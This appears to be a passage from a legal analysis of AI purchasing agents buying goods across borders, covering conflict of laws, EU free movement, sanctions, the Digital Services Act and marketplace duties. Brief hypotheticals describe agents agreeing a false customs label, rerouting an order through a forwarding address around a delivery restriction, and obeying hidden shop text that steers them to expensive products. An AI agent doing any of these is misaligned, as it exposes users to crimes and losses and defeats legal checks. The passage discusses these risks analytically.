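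A recent case may have widened these rules. In July 2025 the High Court let a French and a Dutch bank refuse to pay €212 million on guarantees for a Russian fertiliser plant, because payment would have violated EU sanctions. It found that the banks would have had to pay in France and Italy, which was enough to excuse them under *Ralli Bros*. But it added that a sufficiently serious breach of foreign law could defeat a contract even if payment was due elsewhere. Ostendorf (2025) argues in *Foreign illegality and English courts* that this ground conflicts with earlier decisions, which recognised only *Foster v Driscoll* as an extension of *Ralli Bros*. Beaver (2025) reported in *EuroChem Can Appeal €212M Bond Ruling Over EU Sanctions* that the claimants received permission to appeal that September.

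### The rule in the United States

American courts that follow the Restatement (Second) reach similar results under different rules. Under section 202, the law that governs the contract normally determines the effect of illegality, but a court will usually refuse enforcement if performance is illegal in the place of performance. The exception in section 187(2) for a state's fundamental policy can also defeat the choice of law itself. If the user lived in an American state that prohibited the can, a clause naming German law would therefore probably not help the shop enforce the sale there.

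### Can the user get the money back?

If Irish customs seize the can and the user wants the €20 back, the choice of law does matter, because under Article 12 of Rome I the governing law determines the consequences of a void contract or a failure to perform.

If German law governs and the court treats delivery as impossible, the shop no longer has to deliver, and the buyer no longer owes the price unless the buyer was mainly responsible for the obstacle. The shop would point out that the user's agent entered an Irish address, but the user would have a good answer if the shop's delivery menu included Ireland. If the court instead finds the contract immoral, the user could do worse, because section 817 of the Civil Code can bar a buyer who shared in the wrongdoing from recovering the price.

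Irish judges have more flexibility. Under *Quinn v IBRC* (Supreme Court, 2015), if a statute doesn't state what happens to a contract connected with an offence, courts consider whether the statute's policy requires them to refuse to enforce the contract. In England, *Patel v Mirza* (Supreme Court, 2016) ordered repayment to a man who had handed over £620,000 for a share bet based on inside information, after the bet failed to take place. An innocent buyer of a seized can should have at least as good a case for repayment, but few people would go to court over €20.

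If the can arrives, the user may find it harder to complain. A working can is not obviously defective just because Irish law prohibits it. In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided that a Swiss seller of mussels did not generally have to meet the public-law standards of the buyer's country. That was a sale between businesses under the UN convention, but a shop could make the same argument. The right to cancel within 14 days is also of limited use, because the shop may withhold the refund until it receives the can or proof that the user has sent it, and the user may not be able to post a prohibited weapon legally.

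### Can software take part in a shared plan?

*Foster* and *Regazzoni* both depended on what the parties knew and intended. One could argue that an order placed by software will hardly ever involve a plan to break another country's law. The Dublin user asked for pepper spray and perhaps did not know that Ireland treats it as a firearm. The shop's worker packed it as a routine order. The agent may have retrieved a page about the Irish ban, but that does not give the user an unlawful purpose.

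However, a person who sends a human buyer is often treated as knowing what that buyer learned while arranging the deal. A user who sends software arguably shouldn't be better off. Otherwise, two firms could let their agents negotiate a false customs label, avoid reading the messages, and then enforce the contract as if they were innocent.

The first argument is more convincing for an ordinary consumer, because a human buyer can understand a warning and has a duty to pass it on. But software can carry a plan between people without any intention of its own. If the user writes "get it past Irish customs", the agent asks the shop to label the can as deodorant, and an employee agrees, the user and the employee share a plan in the ordinary sense.

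The case is harder when two agents agree on the false label and no human reads the exchange. A judge following the majority in *Quoine v B2C2* might find that nobody knew of the plan. Mance's honest-trader test would give firms less reason to avoid checking what their agents agree.

Courts often don't need to decide whether there was an unlawful intention, because neither *Ralli Bros* nor Article 9(3) requires one. If the can has to go to Dublin, it is enough that Irish law prohibits the delivery. Intention matters more if the agent has the can sent to a friend in Munich, who will carry it to Ireland. The shop then performs lawfully in Germany, just as Sethia could have delivered the jute to Genoa. An English court applying *Regazzoni* would ask whether the shop knew the can was going on to Ireland.

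The agent's log could be the deciding evidence on that question. It may contain the user's instruction, the pages the agent read, any warning the agent displayed and its messages to the shop. A claim of honest mistake would be stronger if the log showed no sign that anyone knew of the ban, and weaker if it showed that the user had read and dismissed a warning. A provider might therefore be tempted to skip the legal check or keep fewer records. Doing so would not make delivery to Dublin lawful, and it could leave an innocent user unable to prove the mistake.

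## Which bans attach to the goods, the place and the person?

The Irish ban on pepper spray covers the Dublin order because the can is being shipped to Ireland. Other bans depend on who is buying, or on how a sale abroad affects the country with the ban. An agent told only that pepper spray is illegal in Ireland can't work out whether an Irish citizen may buy a can in Munich, or whether a German shop commits an Irish offence by posting one to Ireland, because the answers depend on why a state claims authority over each act.

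### Grounds for regulating a purchase

The American Society of International Law lists five recognised grounds on which a state may regulate conduct: it takes place on the state's territory or is designed to have effects there, is carried out by its nationals, harms its nationals, goes against its vital interests, or is of universal concern, such as piracy. Nearly all the bans a shopper will meet rest on territory, effects or nationality.

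The effects ground is the least settled. The *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, an influential summary by the American Law Institute, covers acts abroad that have, or are intended to have, a substantial effect at home. The fourth edition, as excerpted on H2O's open casebook page for *Chua Han Mow v. United States*, mentions only acts that actually have such an effect. The difference could matter if customs officers seize a parcel before it reaches anyone. In *Chua*, a US appeals court upheld the conviction of a Malaysian who had conspired abroad to send heroin to the United States.

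A state can regulate its own nationals wherever they are. H2O's *United States v. Walczak* (1986) discusses this rule in the case of an American who made a false statement on a US customs form at Vancouver airport. A state can also regulate foreigners abroad to protect its vital interests, and H2O's *United States v. Campbell* lists conspiracy to violate customs laws as an example. So an employee of the German shop who agreed to label the can as deodorant could not assume that only German law mattered.

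Legislatures often claim less authority than international law allows. None of the Irish Firearms Act's rules on possession, sale and import stops an Irish citizen from owning a spray abroad or paying for one with an Irish card. The Irishwoman in Munich may therefore buy a can, as long as she doesn't bring it into Ireland.

The power to make a rule also differs from the power to enforce it. Irish police cannot search a warehouse in Bavaria without German help, and they are unlikely to ask for it over a €20 can.

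### From the shop to the flat

The seller's country normally regulates the sale, but its rules may depend on facts about the buyer. The *Firearms and offensive weapons act, 1990* (1990), an Irish statute, added one such rule to the Firearms Act. It prohibits selling a firearm to anyone who habitually resides in a country on an official list, unless a police superintendent approves. So even a dealer selling over the counter in Dublin would need to know where the customer lives.

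Export rules apply when goods leave a territory. Under EU customs law, a parcel from Germany to Ireland is not an export. If the buyer lived in Boston, the shop would have to check the EU's Anti-Torture Regulation of 2019, which requires a licence to export irritant sprays for riot control or self-protection. The regulation exempts sprays that travellers carry for their own protection, but not a can sent by post, because the user isn't carrying it.

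The same regulation is more lenient about transit, prohibiting the carriage of such sprays across the EU only if the carrier knows that someone intends to use them for torture or similar ill-treatment in a country outside the EU. Great Britain is stricter with a lorry on its way to the Irish ferry. Its Firearms Act 1968 prohibits possessing a spray without official authority, largely regardless of what the possessor knows. In *R v Deyemi* (2007), the English Court of Appeal upheld two men's convictions under the clause that also covers pepper spray, although they said they had mistaken a stun gun for a torch. Prosecutors would have little reason to charge a driver who carried a sealed parcel, but they would not have to prove that the driver knew its contents.

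When the can arrives in Ireland, section 17 applies to whoever imports it. The obvious candidate is the user, who ordered it, though a shop that promised delivery to Dublin might also count as an importer. Customs officers can seize the can even if neither is convicted.

Possession starts when the user has control of the can, and it carries the clearest penalties of any step. According to legalblog.ie's *Control of Firearms*, a person without a firearm certificate risks a fine of up to €5,000, 12 months in prison or both in a lower court, and a fine of up to €20,000 in a higher one. Her.ie (2024) puts the maximum prison sentence for pepper spray at five years. To be guilty, the user probably has to know that the parcel contains a spray, but not that the spray is illegal, since ignorance of the law is no defence.

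Spraying someone is a separate offence from possessing the can. Ireland's Non-Fatal Offences Against the Person Act 1997 defines assault as intentionally or recklessly applying force without lawful excuse, and "force" includes liquid and gas. A person who sprayed an attacker might have a good defence to assault and still be guilty of possession.

| Step | Usual connecting factor | Who commits the offence | Is intent needed? | Example |
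|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale | Seller's location; sometimes the buyer's residence or age | Seller | Often not | Irish Firearms Act, section 10: no sale to residents of listed countries without police approval |
| Export | Place the goods leave | Exporter, usually the shop | Varies; in Germany carelessness can bring a fine | EU Anti-Torture Regulation: licence to export irritant sprays |
| Transit | Territory the goods cross | Carrier | Sometimes knowledge of the end use | Same regulation: no transit if the carrier knows of intended torture |
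| Import | Place the goods arrive | Importer, often the user | Varies; customs can seize without it | Irish Firearms Act, section 17: import licence |
| Possession | Place where the person holds the goods | Whoever controls them | Usually knowledge of the object, not of the ban | Irish Firearms Act, section 2: firearm certificate |
| Use | Place of use | Whoever uses them | Usually | Non-Fatal Offences Against the Person Act 1997, section 2: assault |

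### Exceptions that a simple list would miss

Medicines show how much a country-by-country list would leave out. Ireland bans the supply of prescription medicines by mail order, while Germany allows it under conditions. Germany generally bars imports of medicines it hasn't authorised, but section 73 of its Medicines Act makes an exception for orders from other EU countries if the medicine is legal in the country it comes from, the quantity fits normal personal needs, and no commercial intermediary arranged the purchase.

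The condition about intermediaries was written for human middlemen, but a purchasing agent that a company runs for profit might also count as an intermediary. If so, a patient in Berlin could legally order a medicine by hand but not through an agent. The company could reply that its software is only the patient's tool, like a browser. That argument is weaker if the agent picks the pharmacy and the company earns a commission.

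In the United States, most personal imports of unapproved drugs are illegal, but the Food and Drug Administration tells its staff they may let some through. Staff generally look for a serious condition that has no effective treatment in the United States, and a supply of no more than about three months. An agent would therefore be wrong to call such an order legal or to say that it will certainly be stopped.

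Some bans also depend on the user's age, occupation or licences. German law generally sets a minimum age of 18 for handling weapons but lets 14-year-olds have irritant sprays that carry the official test mark. Irish police officers carry pepper spray, although ordinary residents may not. Hunters and sport shooters can travel in the EU with a European Firearms Pass, and regulations of 1993 extended the Irish rules on firearm certificates to that pass, according to a note in the Law Reform Commission's *Firearms and Offensive Weapons Act 1990* (1990). An agent can't apply these exceptions unless it knows the relevant facts about its user.

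Labels and packaging can also make a sale or import illegal. EU law generally requires hazard labels in an official language of the country where a trader markets the product. A missing English label is the seller's breach and doesn't make the buyer a criminal. The US Lacey Act goes much further, because it bans imports of wildlife taken or sold in violation of foreign law. In *United States v. McNab* (2003), a US appeals court upheld convictions over lobster from Honduras, some of it undersized and packed in plastic bags instead of the cardboard boxes that Honduran rules required. An importer who checked only a list of goods prohibited in the United States would not have learned about the packaging rule.

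### Free movement of goods in the EU

Inside the EU, a national ban may be illegal. Article 34 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) prohibits limits on imports from other member states and all measures with an equivalent effect. Article 36 allows exceptions for public morality, public policy, public security, health and a few other interests, provided the measure is not arbitrary discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. A ban must also be proportionate, so a state can't prohibit a product if a milder rule would protect people equally well.

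The leading case on online orders is *DocMorris* (C-322/01), which the CJEU decided in December 2003. DocMorris, a Dutch pharmacy near the German border, had been selling medicines over the internet to customers in Germany since 2000. German law then reserved many medicines for pharmacies and prohibited pharmacies from sending them by mail order. An association of German pharmacists sued.

The CJEU held that Germany could block medicines it had not authorised, because EU law required authorisation. For authorised medicines, the mail-order ban restricted imports, since a foreign pharmacy depended on the internet to reach German customers, while a German one could sell over the counter. Germany could justify this restriction for prescription medicines, because someone has to check that the prescription is genuine and that the right patient receives the medicine. It could not justify the restriction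 for non-prescription medicines, because an online pharmacist could also give advice and ask questions.

*Rosengren*, a 2007 case, is even closer to an agent's work. Several people in Sweden ordered Spanish wine by mail, and customs seized it. Swedish law let adults bring wine home themselves but not have someone else transport it. Sweden argued that the rule protected young people from alcohol. The CJEU found the rule disproportionate because it applied to buyers of every age and Sweden could have checked ages in other ways.

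The Dublin user would probably fail with the same argument about pepper spray. The user could point out that Germany lets teenagers carry tested sprays, which suggests that a test mark and an age limit would be enough. But the CJEU has repeatedly held that one state's looser rule does not make another's stricter rule disproportionate. Ireland restricts possession of all pepper spray, wherever it was made, and can rely on public security. The EU's firearms directive doesn't help the user either, because it covers guns that fire using a combustible propellant. Even a user with a good case would be taking a risk, since the Swedish wine buyers won only after a seizure and years of litigation.

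### Bans that follow the person

US sanctions often apply to people and companies rather than places. Suppose the Dublin user asks the same agent for a bottle of Cuban rum from a German shop. Ireland and Germany allow the purchase, subject to tax. But the US Cuban Assets Control Regulations prohibit anyone subject to US jurisdiction from buying, transporting or otherwise dealing in Cuban goods, including goods outside the United States. This group includes US citizens and residents wherever they are, US companies, and foreign companies that Americans own or control.

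The agent provider is a US company, so it probably can't let its agent complete the order. An Irish user breaks no law by asking for the rum, but an American neighbour might. PayPal faced a similar problem in 2011, when it demanded that German web shops stop selling Cuban rum and cigars if they wanted to keep using its service, although the sales were legal in Germany.

Other US sanctions prohibit Americans from dealing with listed individuals, firms and banks. An agent could buy a legal product and still put its provider in breach if a listed person owns the shop. The US Treasury can impose civil penalties without proving that the provider knew who owned the shop, but a criminal conviction requires a wilful violation.

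The EU's sanctions have a similar reach. Its main regulation on trade with Russia binds EU nationals inside and outside the Union, companies formed under a member state's law, and anyone doing business at least partly in the EU.

### When obeying one law breaks another

In most of these examples, declining the purchase satisfies every law. The EU's Blocking Statute, a 1996 regulation, removes that option for some companies. Elvinger Hoss' *Foreign sanctions* (2022) explains that Article 5 prohibits people and companies in the EU from complying with the foreign laws listed in an annex, which include US sanctions on Cuba and Iran. A company can ask the European Commission for permission to comply if not complying would seriously damage its interests.

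*Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* was the first case in which the CJEU interpreted the EU Blocking Statute. Plesner's *First ruling on the EU Blocking Statute against US secondary sanctions* (2021) recounts that Bank Melli, a state-owned Iranian bank, had a branch in Germany and bought its telecoms services from Telekom. In November 2018 the United States brought back secondary sanctions, which threaten foreign companies with penalties for dealing with Iran. Less than two weeks later Telekom cancelled the bank's contracts without giving a reason. Its parent group had a large business in the United States.

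The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-124/20 Bank Melli Iran* (2021) confirmed that the prohibition applies even without an order from a US authority, and that the bank could rely on it in a civil lawsuit. A company may normally end a contract without explanation, but if the evidence suggests at first sight that it was complying with US sanctions, it must prove that it had another reason. The judgment also held that cancelling the termination must not cause the company disproportionate economic loss. The German court had to weigh the prohibition against that potential loss, and could consider whether Telekom had asked the Commission for permission.

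The Cuban rum could produce the same conflict. The Blocking Statute may not bind a US parent company, but it does bind an Irish subsidiary, and many US technology firms serve European customers through one. US law prohibits that subsidiary from dealing in the rum, and EU law prohibits it from refusing because of the US rule. It could still decline for a genuine commercial reason, such as a policy against buying any alcohol. A refusal message that cited "US sanctions" would give the customer evidence that the subsidiary had refused because of the US rule.

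American states have a similar dispute over abortion pills. According to ABC News' *3 GOP states go to US Supreme Court* (2026), 13 states ban abortion at all stages of pregnancy, and eight others have shield laws for providers who prescribe pills to patients in those 13. For example, a doctor in New York might hold a video appointment with a patient in Louisiana and mail the pills. Henderson (2026), in *Abortion Shield Laws Face GOP Push at the Supreme Court*, cites an estimate by the Guttmacher Institute, a research group, that patients in states with total bans had 91,000 telehealth abortions in 2025.

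Shield laws stop a provider's home state from helping another state punish the provider, for example by extraditing them or enforcing a judgment. They don't require anyone to send pills. Texas tested New York's law by trying to enforce a $113,000 default judgment against Dr Margaret Carpenter, who practises in New York. A county clerk, Taylor Bruck, refused to file the judgment, and Texas Tribune (2025) reported on 31 October 2025 that a New York judge had dismissed Texas's challenge. The judge, David Gandin, found that Bruck had acted lawfully, according to JURIST's *Judge dismisses Texas bid to enforce abortion judgment against New York doctor*. Texas still has its judgment but can't collect the money in New York.

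The larger case is pending at the US Supreme Court. On 30 September 2026, Louisiana, Arkansas and Alabama's *Motion for Leave to File Bill of Complaint* asked the justices to strike down the shield laws of New York, Massachusetts and California. The three states rely on four grounds:

- the constitutional duty to give "full faith and credit" to other states' laws and judgments
- the equal sovereignty of the states
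- the federal common law of public nuisance
- the limits that the Constitution places on state interference with interstate trade

In their *Brief in Opposition* (30 November 2026), the defendants, New York, Massachusetts and California, argue that other courts can decide these questions. They also dispute that the shield laws cause the plaintiffs' alleged injuries and that the plaintiffs may challenge many separate provisions as a single unit. Mary Ziegler, a law professor and author of several books on abortion law, said in the report carried by ABC News that the plaintiffs would have had a stronger case if they had first asked the highest court of a shield-law state to make its officials cooperate.

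The defendants seem to have the better argument on two points. The Supreme Court has long held that states need not enforce each other's penal laws, and a penalty payable to Texas itself looks rather like a penal claim. The Constitution's extradition clause covers people who flee from a state, and a doctor who never visited Louisiana did not flee from it. The plaintiffs' strongest argument is the practical one that a ban on supplying pills does little if all the suppliers are beyond the state's reach.

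Henderson reports that by 3 December the Court had not said whether it would hear the case, though 18 other Republican attorneys general and 52 members of Congress had urged it to. Providers were still mailing pills. Louisiana is also challenging the federal rules in a lower court, where it argues that nobody should prescribe mifepristone, one of the two drugs usually used for abortion, by telehealth (Associated Press, *Pills are keeping abortion accessible even where it's banned*, 2026). In May the Supreme Court preserved access while that case continues.

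If a user in Louisiana asked an agent to arrange such an order, the agent's provider might face more legal risk than the user, because Louisiana's abortion laws generally punish suppliers and exempt the pregnant woman. A Texas law in effect since December 2025 lets private citizens sue for at least $100,000 from people who supply the pills there. The shield laws mainly protect health-care providers and those who help them, and it is uncertain whether placing an order through software counts as helping.

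### Who commits the crime when software does the buying?

Software bought illegal goods on its own long before language models could shop. In 2014 the artists Carmen Weisskopf and Domagoj Smoljo, who work as !Mediengruppe Bitnik, built the Random Darknet Shopper, a program with $100 in bitcoin to spend each week for three months (Sophos, 2015). It picked a random item on Agora, a hidden online market, paid for it and had it posted to an art gallery in St. Gallen, Switzerland (The World, 2015). The gallery displayed each purchase.

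The purchases included cigarettes, *The Lord of the Rings* as e-books, counterfeit trainers, a scan of a Hungarian passport and ten ecstasy tablets. On 12 January 2015, the day after the exhibition closed, the local public prosecutor's office seized the whole work. The office said it wanted to destroy the drugs to protect third parties. Three months later it returned everything except the tablets, which had tested positive for MDMA, according to the artists' statement in Dazed.

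Nobody was charged. In an order quoted in the artists' account, which Vice reprinted, the prosecutor considered possession of the ecstasy a reasonable way to start a public debate and found that the public interest in the work's questions outweighed the small risk to others. Vice counts 12 of the 13 purchases as legal. That seems high, because ZKM, a German museum of art and media, lists counterfeit clothes and the passport scan among the purchases.

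The case is weak evidence about criminal liability because no court heard it. The prosecutor's reasons also concerned art, so they would not help a Dublin user who wants a can for the walk home. The prosecutor did not accept that nobody is responsible when a program chooses at random. The artists accepted responsibility for what the bot bought, though Weisskopf told Vice that they had never possessed the drugs. Under the Swiss Criminal Code, a person acts intentionally if they consider an offence possible and accept that it may happen. Someone who sends a bot to buy at random from a market full of drugs comes close to meeting that definition.

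The simplest case is a user who asks for something they know is illegal. Criminal law has long treated a person who commits an offence through an unwitting helper as the offender, and a program is even more clearly a tool than such a helper is. If the Dublin user has read about the ban and orders the can anyway, having an agent buy it is no defence.

A user who asks only for "something to keep me safe on the walk home" and is sent pepper spray may not know what the parcel contains until it arrives. Irish courts are wary of convicting people who made an honest mistake of fact, and in *CC v Ireland* (2006) the Supreme Court struck down a serious sexual offence partly because it did not allow that defence. But a user who keeps the can after opening the parcel knows what it is. Under a rule as strict as the British one, even the first few minutes of possession could be an offence.

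The agent provider is harder to convict. Aiding an offence normally requires knowledge of its essential facts, and no employee will have seen the order. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes that holding a human vicariously liable for an autonomous agent's actions is also difficult. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers a situation in which investigators can't identify the user or find the chat logs. Without them, investigators can't tell whether the agent followed its instructions, so it is also difficult to build a case against the developer. The only people they can identify may be the humans the agent hired, whose liability depends on what they knew.

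That gap is narrower for ordinary shopping, because a card and a delivery address usually identify the user. A provider also cannot rely on ignorance indefinitely. If Irish customs seizes a hundred cans that the same agent ordered, and the provider learns of it but changes nothing, a prosecutor will find it much easier to argue that the provider knew what the agent would order next.

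## What do e-commerce rules require of sellers, marketplaces and agents?

A dispute over Nazi memorabilia was an early test of how far an online seller must respect the law of the buyer's country. In 2000 two French groups, the anti-racism league LICRA and the Jewish students' union UEJF, sued Yahoo in Paris because people were offering Nazi objects on its US auction site. The auctions were legal in the United States, but French law prohibited displaying or selling the objects, and anyone in France could open the site.

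The court ordered Yahoo to keep users in France out of those auctions. Yahoo objected that its servers were in the United States, that the order conflicted with American free-speech law, and that blocking by location wouldn't work, according to Past Paper Hero's case summary, *Ligue Contre le Racisme et l'Antisémitisme v. Yahoo! Inc*. A panel of experts appointed by the court estimated that IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, would reveal the location of about 70% of users in France. If Yahoo also asked users to declare their nationality, the figure could approach 90%. The court found this sufficient and confirmed its order in November 2000. Out-Law News put the penalty for disobeying it at around $13,300 a day.

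Rather than appeal in France, Yahoo asked a federal court in California in December 2000 to declare the orders unenforceable, and a judge did so the next year. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed that judgment in August 2004 because the district court lacked jurisdiction over the French groups, according to UNODC's *Yahoo Inc v UEJF and LICRA*, an entry in a United Nations case database. A larger panel reheard the case and dismissed it in January 2006. Opinio Juris' *Ninth Circuit En Banc Dismisses Yahoo! Case* (2006) explains that most of the judges accepted jurisdiction, but those who rejected it and those who thought the dispute was not yet ready for a decision together formed a majority for dismissal. The court therefore never decided whether American free-speech law protects a website from a French order.

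By then Yahoo had banned Nazi items from its auctions worldwide, though it denied the French order was the reason. Americans lost access to auctions that were legal where they lived, much as they would under a strictest-law rule. Other companies filtered by country instead. By 2002 Google was omitting some neo-Nazi pages from its French and German search results while its US site still listed them. In 2012 Twitter hid a German neo-Nazi group's account from users in Germany only.

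A shop that posts goods has less need to guess where the buyer is, because the order contains a delivery address. But agents make IP addresses a less reliable guide to the user's location. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* reports that Meta runs its Muse agent on a virtual machine in its own cloud. A shop that looks up the visitor's IP address may therefore get the location of a data centre, possibly in a different country from the user.

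### The seller's home rules

The EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000 generally puts an online seller under the rules of the member state where it is based. A German shop can design its website, advertise and take orders under German rules, and Article 3 prevents other member states from restricting its online service with their own rules on those matters.

The buyer's country still has considerable authority. The Directive does not cover requirements for goods as such or for their delivery, and an annex exempts obligations under consumer contracts, which Rome I governs. German rules therefore apply to the product page, while Irish rules determine whether the can may be delivered and who may have it.

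The CJEU split an order in this way in *Ker-Optika* (2010), which concerned a Hungarian company that sold contact lenses online. Hungary allowed only specialist shops to sell them. The court applied the Directive to the online offer and the electronic contract, but not to home delivery. Hungary also lost on delivery, under the rules on free movement of goods. An agent that follows the step-by-step rule would have to divide a purchase in much the same way.

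A destination country can also act against a particular foreign website to protect public policy, health, security or consumers. Except in urgent cases, it must first notify the European Commission and ask the seller's home country to act. In *Google Ireland* (2023) the CJEU decided that this exception does not allow general laws aimed at a whole category of services. Ireland might therefore act against one German shop that kept advertising pepper spray to Dubliners, but it could not use the exception to impose new duties on every foreign web shop.

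The Directive can also cover an agent provider, because the provider offers its own online service. The home-country rule benefits only companies established in the EU. If the US provider in the Dublin order serves Europeans through an Irish subsidiary, Irish rules would generally apply to the online side of that service throughout the EU. If it serves them from California, each member state can apply its own rules.

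### A right to buy, but not to delivery

The Geo-blocking Regulation of 2018 lets customers in one member state shop on a website in another on the same terms as local customers. A shop may not block them from its site or redirect them without their consent. If the shop accepts the same brand and type of card from its own country and can authenticate the payment, it also may not refuse a customer's card because a bank in another member state issued it.

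The Regulation does not require the shop to deliver abroad. If it delivers only within Germany, the Dublin user can still buy the can and collect it in Munich, or have it sent to a friend there.

An exception applies if EU law, or national law that complies with EU law, prevents the trader from selling to certain customers or in certain territories. This exception would probably not help a German shop that refused to sell the can over the counter to a visitor from Dublin, because the Irish restrictions are on possessing the can in Ireland and importing it there. So the shop might have to sell the can to someone who can't legally take it home. Under the recitals, a trader that only sells on local terms also doesn't have to follow the product rules of the customer's country or tell the customer about them.

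The EU's Consumer Rights Directive requires web shops to state any delivery restrictions by the start of the ordering process, so an agent can usually find them. But an agent can easily misread them, because a shop's willingness to deliver to a country is no evidence that the goods are legal there. The shop may leave Ireland off its list because of postage costs, or include it without having thought about the Firearms Act.

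Parcel-forwarding services create a similar problem. An agent trying hard to complete the task might notice that the shop doesn't deliver to Ireland and have the order sent to a forwarding address in Germany. The shop would then have made an ordinary domestic sale, and the user would be the one importing a prohibited weapon.

### Which listings must a marketplace remove?

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, regulates companies that transmit or store other people's content, including marketplaces. It defines illegal content as information that breaks EU law or any member state's law that complies with EU law. This includes information connected with the sale of products. If the German shop listed its can on a marketplace that ships to Ireland, the offer could be illegal content in Ireland even though it is lawful in Germany.

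The marketplace doesn't necessarily have to remove the listing everywhere. According to the DSA's recitals, an official order based only on national law should normally take effect only in the country that issued it. The marketplace could hide the can from customers with Irish addresses and keep selling it in Germany, much as Google and Twitter blocked neo-Nazi content in some countries but not others.

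Three articles apply specifically to marketplaces, though small companies are largely exempt:

- Article 30 requires a marketplace to collect each professional seller's name, address, contact details and payment account before it lets the seller trade, and to make its best efforts to check them.
- Article 31 requires it to design its site so that sellers can display the information the law demands, and to make reasonable efforts to check products at random against official databases of illegal goods.
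- Article 32 applies once the marketplace learns that a seller has offered an illegal product. It must then warn everyone who bought the product in the previous six months, or publish a notice if it lacks their contact details.

None of these articles requires the marketplace to compare each listing with the law of each country it ships to, and another provision of the DSA prohibits member states from imposing a general duty to monitor. Under Article 30, sellers must also promise to offer only products that comply with EU law. A German seller could keep that promise and still send a can to Dublin, because the ban there comes from Irish law, not EU law. An agent should not infer from a marketplace listing that someone has checked the destination country's law.

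Article 32 may also work badly when an agent places the order. If the agent registers with an email address that only the provider reads, the marketplace will send its warning about an illegal product there, and the user will learn of it only if the provider passes it on.

The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, adds duties for the seller. It covers online offers aimed at consumers in the EU, under a test similar to the one for directed activity. A US shop that targets Irish buyers needs a responsible person based in the EU, and its offer must name the manufacturer, picture and identify the product, and include any safety warnings. Marketplaces must generally act on an authority's order about a dangerous product within two working days.

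An agent can use this information to identify a product more reliably, but the Regulation is about safety. It leaves each country free to restrict who may own a safe product, so far as the treaty rules on free movement allow. Irish law, for example, treats a can of pepper spray as a firearm even if it is well made and has all the right warnings.

### Shein and Temu

The case against Shein, an online fashion retailer and marketplace founded in China, shows how these duties work when a national authority finds illegal goods. On 1 November 2025, French authorities reported that child-like sex dolls were on sale on its site. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against Shein and its questionable business practices*, Shein quickly withdrew the dolls and suspended the sellers' accounts. The French government asked a Paris court to suspend the site for three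 months. The court refused in December because it considered a suspension disproportionate, but it ordered age checks for sexual products.

The European Commission announced formal proceedings against Shein under the Digital Services Act on 17 February 2026 (European Commission, *Commission launches investigation into Shein under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It is examining how Shein limits the sale of illegal products, as well as addictive features and the lack of transparency in its product recommendations. The Commission can supervise Shein directly because the site has more than 45 million monthly users in the EU and has counted as a "very large online platform" since April 2024 (Lewis Silkin, *Digital Services Act Shein becomes the latest VLOP to face formal proceedings*, 2026). The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, is helping because Shein bases its EU operations in Ireland (Irish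 Legal News, *Formal investigation into Shein under EU Digital Services Act*).

A product that French officials found on Shein led to a European investigation with Irish help, even though Shein had already removed the product. The opening of proceedings shows that a very large marketplace can't meet its duties just by deleting whatever the authorities report, though it does not establish that Shein broke the law.

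The Commission went further against Temu, another marketplace with Chinese origins, and fined it €200 million. It found that Temu had assessed the risk of illegal products poorly, partly because Temu relied on general information about e-commerce, and that EU users were very likely to encounter such products there (Lewis Silkin, *European Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). An agent that depended on Temu to screen out illegal goods would often have been wrong.

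Both cases concern the marketplace's duties. A buyer can still commit an offence by possessing an item the marketplace should have removed.

### Trader, marketplace, intermediary or tool?

None of these laws has a category called "purchasing agent", so an agent provider's duties depend on which existing category it fits, and it may fit more than one.

| Category | When it fits best | Main consequence | Main difficulty |
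|---|---|---|---|
| Trader | The provider offers the agent to consumers as a business | It must inform its users properly and not mislead them | This makes it the supplier of the agent, not the seller of the can |
| Marketplace | Merchants supply their catalogues and users buy inside the agent's app | It must identify sellers and explain how it ranks offers | An agent that browses the open web may have no agreement with any merchant |
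| Intermediary | The provider only transmits or stores other people's information | It is largely protected from liability until it learns of illegal content | An agent chooses products and writes its own recommendations |
| Buyer's tool | The user directs the agent and the shop deals with the user | The user is the buyer | The provider may influence the choice more than the user does |

The marketplace category is the hardest to apply because EU laws define it differently. The DSA's marketplace rules apply to platforms that store information at someone else's request and make it available to the public. An agent that fills in the German shop's own order form does neither. The Consumer Rights Directive's broader definition covers software that a trader operates and that lets consumers conclude distance contracts with other traders, which fits a purchasing agent fairly well. On that reading,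 the provider must tell the user how it ranks offers and whether the seller is a business, even if it has no duty to vet sellers under the DSA.

The argument against this reading is that a web browser also "allows" people to buy things, and nobody calls a browser a marketplace. A provider looks more like a marketplace if it selects the offers, takes the payment and earns a commission than if it only opens the shop's page, as a browser does.

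The trader category is easier to apply, and it may matter more for banned goods. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, it is always unfair to give the impression that a product can legally be sold when it cannot. If the agent tells a Dublin user "I found a great pepper spray for €14, shall I order it?", the user could argue that the provider gave this impression. The provider would answer that the spray is legally sold in Germany, but that is a weak defence when the agent has the Irish delivery address and is offering to send the spray there.

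### Rules written for a person at a screen

*Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a July 2026 paper by the law professor Christoph Busch for the Brussels think tank CERRE, argues that EU consumer law assumes a human makes the purchasing decision. The payment button rule, for example, requires a consumer to acknowledge explicitly that an order creates an obligation to pay. Busch considers it unresolved whether an agent can do this for the consumer. The question is harder when software sends orders directly to other software and there is no button.

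This could leave the shop with an unexpected loss. Under the Consumer Rights Directive, a consumer isn't bound if the shop fails to obtain the acknowledgement properly. If the user approves the can in the agent's app and the agent then clicks the German shop's button, the user might later argue that no consumer clicked it. A court would probably reject that argument if the user had approved the price in the app, because the user did acknowledge the payment, though on a different screen. The outcome is harder to predict if the user had authorised a month of purchases in advance.

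Busch also notes that EU law protects consumers from dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate people into choices, but does not protect their agents from similar tricks. A shop might hide text on its page that instructs agents to choose the most expensive product. The existing rules also give little guidance on how the user, the provider and the shop should share the loss when an agent buys the wrong product.

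CERRE recommends that lawmakers settle whether contracts made through agents are valid, build information duties and consent into the technical protocols that agents use, and set stricter or looser rules depending on how independently an agent acts. Busch thinks waiting is now riskier than acting early, because the EU regulated online platforms only after a few companies had come to dominate the market.

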